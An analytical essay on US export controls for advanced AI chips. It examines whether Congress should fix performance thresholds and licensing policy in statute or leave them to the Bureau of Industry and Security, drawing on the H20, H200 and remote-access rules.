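# Export controls on advanced AI chips: should Congress set the parameters in statute or leave them to the Bureau of Industry and Security?

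## How US chip export controls work and who decides what

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before shipping certain high-performance processors abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licenses. The controls mainly target China, and the chips they cover are mostly Nvidia and AMD designs that data centers use to train and run AI models. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 under broad authority from Congress and has changed them repeatedly since. In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties tried to write some of the details into law. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), Chow reported in July on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense policy bill. One bill from this period, the AI OVERWATCH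 Act, would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary nations (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026).

The official reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian technology to defense modernization. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained the link to AI, saying that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Chips are also practical to control because so few firms can make them. Khawam describes a supply chain in which American companies design the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the manufacturing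 equipment. China's own chipmakers cannot produce as many advanced chips as its AI companies want.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has worked from a different theory, that the United States does better by selling China some chips, keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and collecting a 25 percent tariff. The two theories call for very different rules, and under current law a president can switch from one to the other without asking Congress to change the statute.

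### From the Constitution to the control list

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". The president's authority over commercial exports comes from statutes. Khawam counts four comprehensive ones since 1949 for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Critics of the AI OVERWATCH Act have argued that it trespasses on the president's own powers in foreign affairs. Khawam responds that Congress has previously banned some exports outright and removed others from the Commerce Department's control. That seems right, which leaves the question of how Congress should use its power.

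Congress has sometimes been careless with the delegation. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date, and Congress let the act lapse in 1994, revived it for some months in 2000 and 2001, and then let it lapse for good. The power did not return to Congress, because presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and renewing the declaration every year. This reliance on emergency powers ended on 13 August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) stressed that the new authority was permanent.

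Under ECRA, according to the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) and a later edition of the Code, the president "shall control" the export of items under US jurisdiction, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. Most of the work falls to the Secretary of Commerce, as it did under earlier law. A 1977 executive order, reprinted in the United States Code, delegated the president's powers under the export act then in force to the Secretary. Under ECRA the Secretary keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, revokes them and creates exceptions. The Secretary may also tell a single company that it needs a license, without publishing a rule; exporters call this an "is informed" letter. The Secretary must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on all of these decisions.

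BIS does this work for the Secretary through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the list of controlled goods. BIS is one of several licensing agencies. According to Casey's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Commerce licenses dual-use goods and some defense articles, State licenses munitions, and Treasury administers sanctions-based restrictions. AI chips fall under Commerce's authority because they are dual-use, meaning that a bank or hospital can use the same processor as an army.

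ECRA sets no performance limit for any chip, but its statement of policy is fairly demanding on paper. The executive branch may use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. One clause calls for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also has "the flexibility to be adapted to address new threats". In 2018, Congress therefore asked for both the predictability that one side of the present dispute wants and the flexibility that the other wants, without saying which should take priority.

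The checks that hold BIS to that policy are weak. Congress exempted most of what the agency does under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that requires agencies to take public comment before issuing rules and lets affected parties challenge those rules in court. BIS usually invites comments anyway, but often after a rule has taken effect. The president must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the regulations, and Commerce sends Congress a report every year, but neither committee has to approve the changes. A person who willfully breaks one of the rules faces up to 20 years in prison, so a numerical threshold that BIS set without a vote in Congress can determine whether a sale is a serious crime.

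### How the rules measure a chip

The entry on the control list for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It rests on two quantities. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computation is D = A × B + C, a step that neural networks repeat an enormous number of times. Manufacturers' datasheets count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the values the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

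Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the dense figure. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, BIS uses the highest value.

The other quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

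The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The "applicable" area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the kind that leading-edge factories make. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

In October 2023 BIS set these thresholds for 3A090. A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
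|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The density tests matter for smaller chips. If a designer split a die with a TPP of 4,800 into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,400, well under the threshold, and a buyer could purchase twice as many. But halving the die doesn't change its density, so if the original's density was 5.92 or above, both halves would still fall under 3A090.a.

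Density also means that two equally fast chips can get different treatment. Take a data center chip with a TPP of 2,000. On a die of 300 square millimeters, its density is 6.7 and it falls under 3A090.a. On 400 square millimeters, its density is 5.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. On 700 square millimeters, its density is 2.9 and 3A090 doesn't cover it. A company that wants to keep a chip outside 3A090 can slow it down or keep the same speed and use a larger die. The larger die costs more but may be worth it if the market is large enough.

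A chip's legal status also depends partly on how its maker designs and markets it. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 falls outside 3A090 if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which excludes many gaming cards. The October 2023 rule also created a license exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, for data center chips in 3A090.b and for chips in 3A090.a that have a TPP of at least 4,800 but are designed and marketed for other uses.

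### Four layers at which someone can set a limit

A chip sale depends on several separate decisions, so the question of who should write the rules is too broad. These decisions can be split into four layers.

| Layer | What it settles | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authority | Which goods and transactions the government may regulate at all | Congress, in ECRA |
| Technical threshold | Which chips need a license, and for which destinations | BIS, by rule, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy |
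| Licensing policy | How BIS approaches applications, from presumption of approval to presumption of denial | BIS, by rule |
| Single license | Whether a particular buyer gets a particular shipment, and on what conditions | BIS together with State, Defense and Energy |

**Scope of authority.** ECRA is broad, but it may not cover cloud computing. The act applies to "items", which it defines as commodities, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents computing time on chips in Malaysia receives none of these in any obvious sense. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to cloud services. That November, BIS acted on the same problem without a new law in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It required a license for the chips themselves when the exporter knows they are going to a data center that will supply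 a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. ECRA counts a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS relied on this to cover data centers that take on such customers later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million TPP in aggregate, or about 758 H100s. The law firm also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deals contestable. So Congress sets the outer limits of BIS's authority, but BIS has considerable room to decide where those limits lie.

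A technical threshold restricts exports only once it is tied to destinations. In October 2023 BIS required licenses to export 3A090 chips to a set of country groups that included China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, but not close allies. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there pass chips on, but exempted companies with US headquarters or US parents. BIS can also correct its own drafting mistakes. It published a rule on due diligence for chip sales on 16 January 2025 and had corrected the 3A090 entry by 14 February (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Correcting a mistake in a statute would ordinarily require another act of Congress.

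Licensing policy gets less attention than the thresholds but probably matters as much. In 2023 BIS reviewed most applications to sell 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban. In January 2026 it moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review. This included the H100, which is an H200 with less and slower memory. Exporters still needed a license for these chips but were more likely to get one.

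Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions that came with the change. A US laboratory must test the product before export. The exporter must certify that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that the sales will not delay American orders. It must also submit its customer's procedures for keeping prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. BIS set all of these limits in a rule about how it handles applications.

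The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any license application submitted to BIS and recommend approval, conditions or denial. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out these procedures, and Congress endorsed them in ECRA. If the three departments disagree with one another or with Commerce, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which includes all four departments. Its chair, a Commerce official, normally decides after hearing the others. For a few categories, including commercial communications satellites and "emerging or foundational technology", ECRA allows the committee to decide by majority vote instead.

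A department that loses a licensing dispute can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The Defense Department can therefore delay a chip license by appealing to higher officials, but it cannot veto the license.

Congress has little part in licensing. The law keeps license applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can get them on request, but has to know what to request.

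Even so, ECRA already contains some fixed instructions from Congress that go beyond defining the scope of controls, though none was written for chips. It sets a licensing policy by requiring the Secretary to deny a license for activity that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. It also requires a license for exports that could significantly strengthen the military of a state sponsor of terrorism, and congressional committees must be notified at least 30 days before that license is issued. China is not on the terrorism list, so ECRA requires no such notice for its chip licenses. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add one. According to Khawam, the version that a House committee passed in January 2026 would require Commerce to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing chips of the H200's class for China. That notice, like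 a fixed licensing policy for chips, would extend methods that ECRA uses elsewhere, while a performance threshold in statute would be a larger departure from the act.

### Who decides in practice

The table shows who formally holds each decision, but two recent episodes suggest that BIS has less independence than the table implies. President Trump announced on social media in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and Mayer Brown reads the January rule as essentially a codification of that announcement. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the November 2026 rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's own security staff. ECRA does not name Treasury among the departments the Secretary must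 consult, although it allows consultation with other agencies "as appropriate".

Nothing here is obviously unlawful, since Congress gave the authority to the president. But leaving chip controls to BIS seems to mean leaving the most important decisions to the White House, with BIS supplying the legal text and the expertise. Defenders of delegation tend to picture engineers and licensing officers adjusting technical limits as chips improve. Some of that surely happens, and the agency says it worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the 2023 parameters.

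The layers also interact, so Congress could easily write the wrong one into law. If it set only the TPP thresholds in statute, the executive branch could still license every chip above them. A statutory ban on sales to China would rule out licenses for those sales, but if BIS still set the thresholds, it could exempt a chip by raising them. Congressional review of individual licenses would let legislators object case by case without changing the thresholds or the licensing policy. A limit that suits this year's chips may be too loose or too tight in two years. Congress therefore has to decide which of these four layers, if any, to fix in statute, and for how long.

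## How the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and changes chip rules

BIS can change a chip control by publishing a rule, writing to a single company, issuing guidance on what an existing rule means, or announcing that it will not enforce a rule. It has done all four since 2022. People who favor delegation argue that this freedom lets BIS keep up with chip designers and smugglers as Congress could not. The record only partly supports this argument. BIS has moved fast at times, but its fastest changes mostly followed a White House decision to change policy. It usually took ten months or more to respond to new chips and new forms of evasion.

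### What the exemption removes

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most agencies to invite comments on a proposed rule, respond to the important ones, and normally wait at least 30 days after publishing the final text before it takes effect. If someone sues, a court can strike down the rule because the agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons.

ECRA's exemption is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) listing the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act that do not apply. The list includes section 553, which requires agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date, and sections 701 to 706, which contain the ordinary right to sue an agency and the standards courts use to judge its reasoning. Congress kept hearing rights for companies that face civil penalties, so a company gets more procedural protection when BIS fines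 it for breaking a rule than when BIS writes the rule.

Courts will still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA. An annotated edition of the U.S. Code lists two such cases. FedEx objected that BIS held it liable for customers' shipments that it did not know were illegal, and Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its placement on a trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against both in 2022. To win, a company has to show that BIS plainly exceeded its statute, so a chipmaker that argues only that a performance threshold is irrational has almost no case.

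Two checks remain, and both depend on Congress. First, the president must give the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee advance notice of amendments, with reasons. ECRA sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning would seem to satisfy it. The second check is the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that the ECRA exemption doesn't mention because it is in a different chapter of the Code. It requires agencies to send every new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval under fast procedures, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The president can veto the resolution, and presumably would if he had ordered the rule himself.

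### The instruments, from proposed rule to press release

BIS's instruments differ mainly in how many people outside the agency have to hear about a change before it binds anyone.

| Instrument | Who takes part | Time until it takes effect | Ways to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy; White House budget office if significant; the public beforehand | Often a year or more | Comments beforehand; disapproval by Congress; narrow lawsuits |
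| Interim final rule | The same agencies; the public afterwards | Days to weeks after release | Comments afterwards; disapproval by Congress; narrow lawsuits |
| Final rule with no proposal | The same agencies | Two days after release in January 2026 | Disapproval by Congress; narrow lawsuits |
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce, after consulting the three departments | On receipt | Narrow lawsuits, realistically only by the recipient |
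| Guidance | BIS, with no advance notice to Congress unless it amends the regulations | At once | Requests for clarification; disapproval by Congress if it amounts to a rule |
| Announced non-enforcement | Commerce | At once | Disapproval by Congress, on the GAO's reading |

The three departments that Commerce consults cannot veto rules or letters. The White House has more control because its Office of Management and Budget reviews "significant" rules, including the January 2026 rule, under Executive Order 12866.

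BIS routinely uses interim final rules, and it did not use a proposed rule for any of the main chip controls from 2022 to 2026. Agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026). Comments can still lead to corrections, but companies have to comply in the meantime, and ECRA sets no deadline for BIS to respond to comments.

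The January 2026 final rule gave the public less of a say than an interim rule would have. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the ECRA exemption, took no comments beforehand and opened no comment period afterwards.

An "is informed" letter requires even less procedure. It doesn't amend the regulations, so BIS doesn't have to notify the two committees. The Congressional Review Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules that address an identified entity and its specific circumstances. A letter to one chipmaker very likely fits. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and the public tends to learn of them when the recipient has to warn its shareholders. The recipient could sue on the narrow grounds above, but it would be suing the agency that decides its license applications.

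Guidance is supposed to explain the law without changing it, but it can still greatly affect companies. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, risked violating US export controls and could lead to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology to make the chips without a license, and an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids dealing in illegally exported or produced goods. BIS could therefore discourage companies around the world from buying a foreign product without amending its regulations. It could revise such statements just as easily. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted that the accompanying press release was updated three days later.

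### Chips built to fit the rules

The government first imposed the chip controls by letter. Nvidia, in its quarterly report of May 2026, dates the first restrictions to August 2022, when the government required licenses to send the company's A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS published its general rule that October.

That rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, computing power equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS included the second threshold because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass data to each other. But a designer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold. Nvidia cut the A100's data exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its computing power alone, and was selling the result in China as the A800 by November 2022. It later made a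 similar change to the H100 and called that chip the H800.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It replaced the data exchange test with the combination of TPP and performance density that 3A090 still uses, which extended the controls to the A800, the H800 and a top gaming card, the RTX 4090. Chinese companies could buy these chips legally until the new rule took effect in November 2023, about a year after the A800 appeared, and a year is a long time in this market.

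The same revision also covered buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide license requirement for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Without that requirement, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also extended the presumption of denial to all 22 embargoed countries and Macau. It had used another letter in July 2023 to require licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to other regions, including parts of the Middle East, three months before it published a rule covering countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

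Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new thresholds. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Because its die is large, its performance density is only about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which 3A090 starts to apply to chips with that TPP. But the 2023 thresholds did not count memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 was better at this work than one would expect from its TPP.

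BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, again by letter and about 18 months after the rule that the chip was built to satisfy. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS had in effect set a new technical threshold in a private letter, and the public learned of it from a securities filing. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reported that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future" and that the government imposed it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

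The license requirement stayed, but the government started granting licenses within four months. It began reviewing H20 applications in late July, as executives said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and issued the first licenses in August. It expected a share of the revenue but never put that into a regulation. The H20 had the same memory and could go into the same supercomputers as in April, but the administration had changed its view of whether selling it to China was a good idea. By then, Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

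BIS was quicker when the problem involved chip factories. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, which suggested that Huawei had ordered it through another company. BIS issued its rule on due diligence for chip sales by mid-January 2025, about three months later. The rule requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers unless they can show otherwise. This is probably the best example of BIS responding as quickly as defenders of delegation say it can.

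### The rule that BIS stopped enforcing

In the same week, the Biden administration published its most ambitious chip control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule, required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, sorted countries into three tiers, and for the first time controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and that 15 May was both the general compliance date and the last day for comments. Companies would therefore have had to start complying before BIS could consider all of their comments.

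The Trump administration took office a week after the rule took effect. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and would rescind and replace it later. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether this announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO asked Commerce for its views in December, received a reply at the end of January, and issued its decision on 12 May 2026. GAO concluded that it could not yet review the rescission planned in the press release, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it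 took effect.

Commerce argued that the press release was not a final action, relying on court decisions about when a private party may sue an agency. GAO replied that those decisions don't govern Congress's oversight of rules. Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that agencies can set enforcement priorities. It had earlier found that the Education Department did not need to submit to Congress a 12-month grace period for student loan borrowers, because the borrowers still owed the payments and interest kept accruing. But Commerce went further and set aside a whole rule for everyone it covered. Commerce also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undercut its claim that this was an internal matter.

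GAO's reasoning seems right, but the decision had little practical effect, and BIS continued not to enforce the rule. GAO can't compel an agency to submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act limits what courts can do when an agency fails to do so. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that GAO had confirmed BIS had not submitted the press release, and that BIS had not said whether it would.

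Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, even though the government had promised not to enforce it, because it was still law and the limitation period for export violations is five years. A later administration might enforce the rule against sales made in the meantime, although a company that relied on the press release would have a good argument in its defense. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

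BIS gained little by issuing a press release instead of a rule. The ECRA exemption would have let it publish a final rule rescinding the framework without a proposal or comment period, and put it into effect within days. BIS would have had to draft the legal text, notify the two committees and submit the rule to Congress, which is less than other agencies usually have to do.

BIS took the formal route in suspending a different control, a rule that extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies. It submitted the one-year suspension to Congress, which gave senators the chance to vote on it. The U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), a resolution to disapprove the suspension, reached the Senate calendar on 30 April 2026. Any such resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

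### How non-enforcement opened a gap

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it cast doubt on older provisions that the rule also contained. One was the worldwide license requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which dated from 2023 and was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section. Exporters could reasonably ask whether BIS would still enforce it there.

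More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied wherever the subsidiary was located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". This claim has some support, because BIS's January 2026 rule had already referred to a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which gave careful exporters at least one warning.

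But if the requirement had applied all along, any unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia during that year was illegal. Even so, BIS's guidance allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. That was probably sensible, since shutting down running data centers over an ambiguity the government had created would have been hard to defend. BIS therefore used guidance both to announce that a requirement was in force and to soften its consequences.

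### Permission for the H200

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips shows how quickly BIS can loosen a control. President Trump announced the policy in early December 2025. BIS released the rule on 13 January, about five weeks later, and it took effect on 15 January.

BIS limited the new case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This put memory bandwidth, which BIS had first used to restrict the H20 by letter, into a published rule. BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit the products it wanted to allow. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit. The 25 percent tariff that accompanied the rule fits the products even more closely. Mayer Brown reports that it applies to chips in two narrow TPP bands, 14,000 to 17,500 and 20,800 to 21,100. The H200 falls in the lower band and the MI325X in the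 upper one.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it was already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, a condition that suggests BIS had learned from the A800 and the H20. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip for China just under the ceilings and expect that review.

Exporters must also certify that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers, and they must list remote users connected to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The testing lab must have no financial interest in the sale, and it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States first, where the lab tests them and the tariff applies.

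BIS granted the first H200 licenses in February 2026, for small quantities and specific customers. By late May Nvidia had earned nothing from them, and it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### Remote access and five more countries

The interim final rule of November 2026 went in the opposite direction at a similar speed. BIS announced it on Sunday 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centers that already supply a significant volume of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies need a license within 90 days, by mid-February. BIS will therefore have about four weeks after comments close to revise the rule before that deadline.

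The drafters seem to have anticipated evasion. The limit of 12 million TPP applies across "linked data centers", which pool their resources and act as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing chips among several buildings. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows its users.

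The Bureau of Industry and Security also allowed the Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the five named in the rule after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under that provision, the Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to a new country without consulting the Departments of Defense or Energy.

BIS was not especially quick to address the underlying problem. Its binding rule came in November, ten months after the House passed its bill on remote access, and the practice was already known in January. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule arrived amid global attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which may have influenced the timing. Still, the House bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

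### Staff, money and licenses

A rule written in five weeks is of limited use if nobody can enforce it, and BIS's budget appears small for its task. Congress gave it $191 million in fiscal year 2024 for all of its export controls, which cover far more than chips. The spending package for fiscal year 2026 increased the bureau's budget and, according to Mayer Brown, set aside at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on who may use 3A090 chips and for what.

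The workload is also growing. BIS expected the January 2026 rule alone to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. Each application may cover a large number of chips and come with a long file. BIS estimated that the additional paperwork would take exporters 28.3 hours a year in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That looks far too low. An exporter might be able to fill in the form in that time, but could hardly document its American sales, show that no American order will be delayed, collect its customer's screening procedures and list the remote users.

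The November rule gives BIS more applications to check, covering five more countries and existing data centers, and BIS has promised to review the data center applications case by case. It has shifted part of the checking to companies. Exporters certify the facts, private labs test the chips, and data centers and foreign factories investigate their customers. This reduces the staff BIS needs, but it makes the agency depend on firms that want the sale to go through. One bill in Congress would give the agency more technical experts.

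### How flexible BIS has been

The table sorts the main changes by what prompted them. It omits the October 2022 rule and the AI Diffusion Rule because both set out new policies and have no obvious starting date.

| Change | Prompted by | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of October 2023 | Chips designed around the 2022 rule | About 12 months |
| Foundry rule of January 2025 | TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor | About 3 months |
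| H20 letter of April 2025 | Chip designed around the 2023 rule | About 18 months after that rule |
| Non-enforcement of May 2025 | New administration | About 4 months |
| H20 licenses of August 2025 | New policy | About 4 months after the letter |
| H200 rule of January 2026 | President's announcement | About 5 weeks |
| Subsidiary guidance of May 2026 | Gap left by non-enforcement | More than 12 months |
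| Data center rule of November 2026 | Remote access and diversion | At least 10 months |

The policy changes all took four months or less, while four of the five responses to technology, evasion or a gap in the rules took at least ten months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS. Loosening a control is easier than designing a threshold that engineers can't get around, and the starting dates involve judgment. For example, the H20 delay is shorter if counted from when the chip went on sale. There are also only eight cases. But if the system existed mainly to track technology, I would expect the reverse pattern, or at least a less lopsided one.

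Procedure also can't have caused the delays, because BIS had almost none to follow. The time presumably went into noticing the problem, agreeing on a response within the government and deciding whether the president wanted one. A statute that only gave BIS more freedom would do little to speed up any of these steps. More staff might help BIS notice problems sooner.

The same freedom lets BIS reverse itself quickly. It restricted the H20 and began licensing it within four months, and neither decision required a public explanation or a vote. Mandatory comment periods would have delayed the loosening of controls on the H200, but also the foundry rule and the data center rule. While the comments came in, Chinese companies could have kept renting the chips or stockpiled them. Such procedures would therefore mostly protect whichever rule was already in force, and would not reliably make the controls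 stricter or looser.

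## How a fixed performance threshold ages

A performance threshold goes out of date as chips change, whether BIS or Congress set it. BIS's threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia's newest chip has a TPP of about 140,000. An outdated threshold can be too strict for some chips and too loose for others, and Congress would find it harder to replace than BIS would.

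### How fast the chips have changed

The table covers the main data center chips since 2020, including Huawei's best. The dates for the American chips and several of the speeds come from the hardware database of Epoch AI, a research group. The last column gives memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The 3A090 thresholds don't include bandwidth.

| Chip | Released | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
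|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | May 2020 | 5,000 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | September 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | November 2023 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | March 2024 (announced) | 36,000 | 8 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 20,900 | 6 |
| Nvidia H200 | November 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | August 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |
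| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 4.0 |

Most of the bandwidth figures come from the chipmakers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the figures for the H100, H200 and B200, and AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives 48 TB/s for a set of eight MI325X chips, or 6 TB/s each. Rubin is already selling in volume. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

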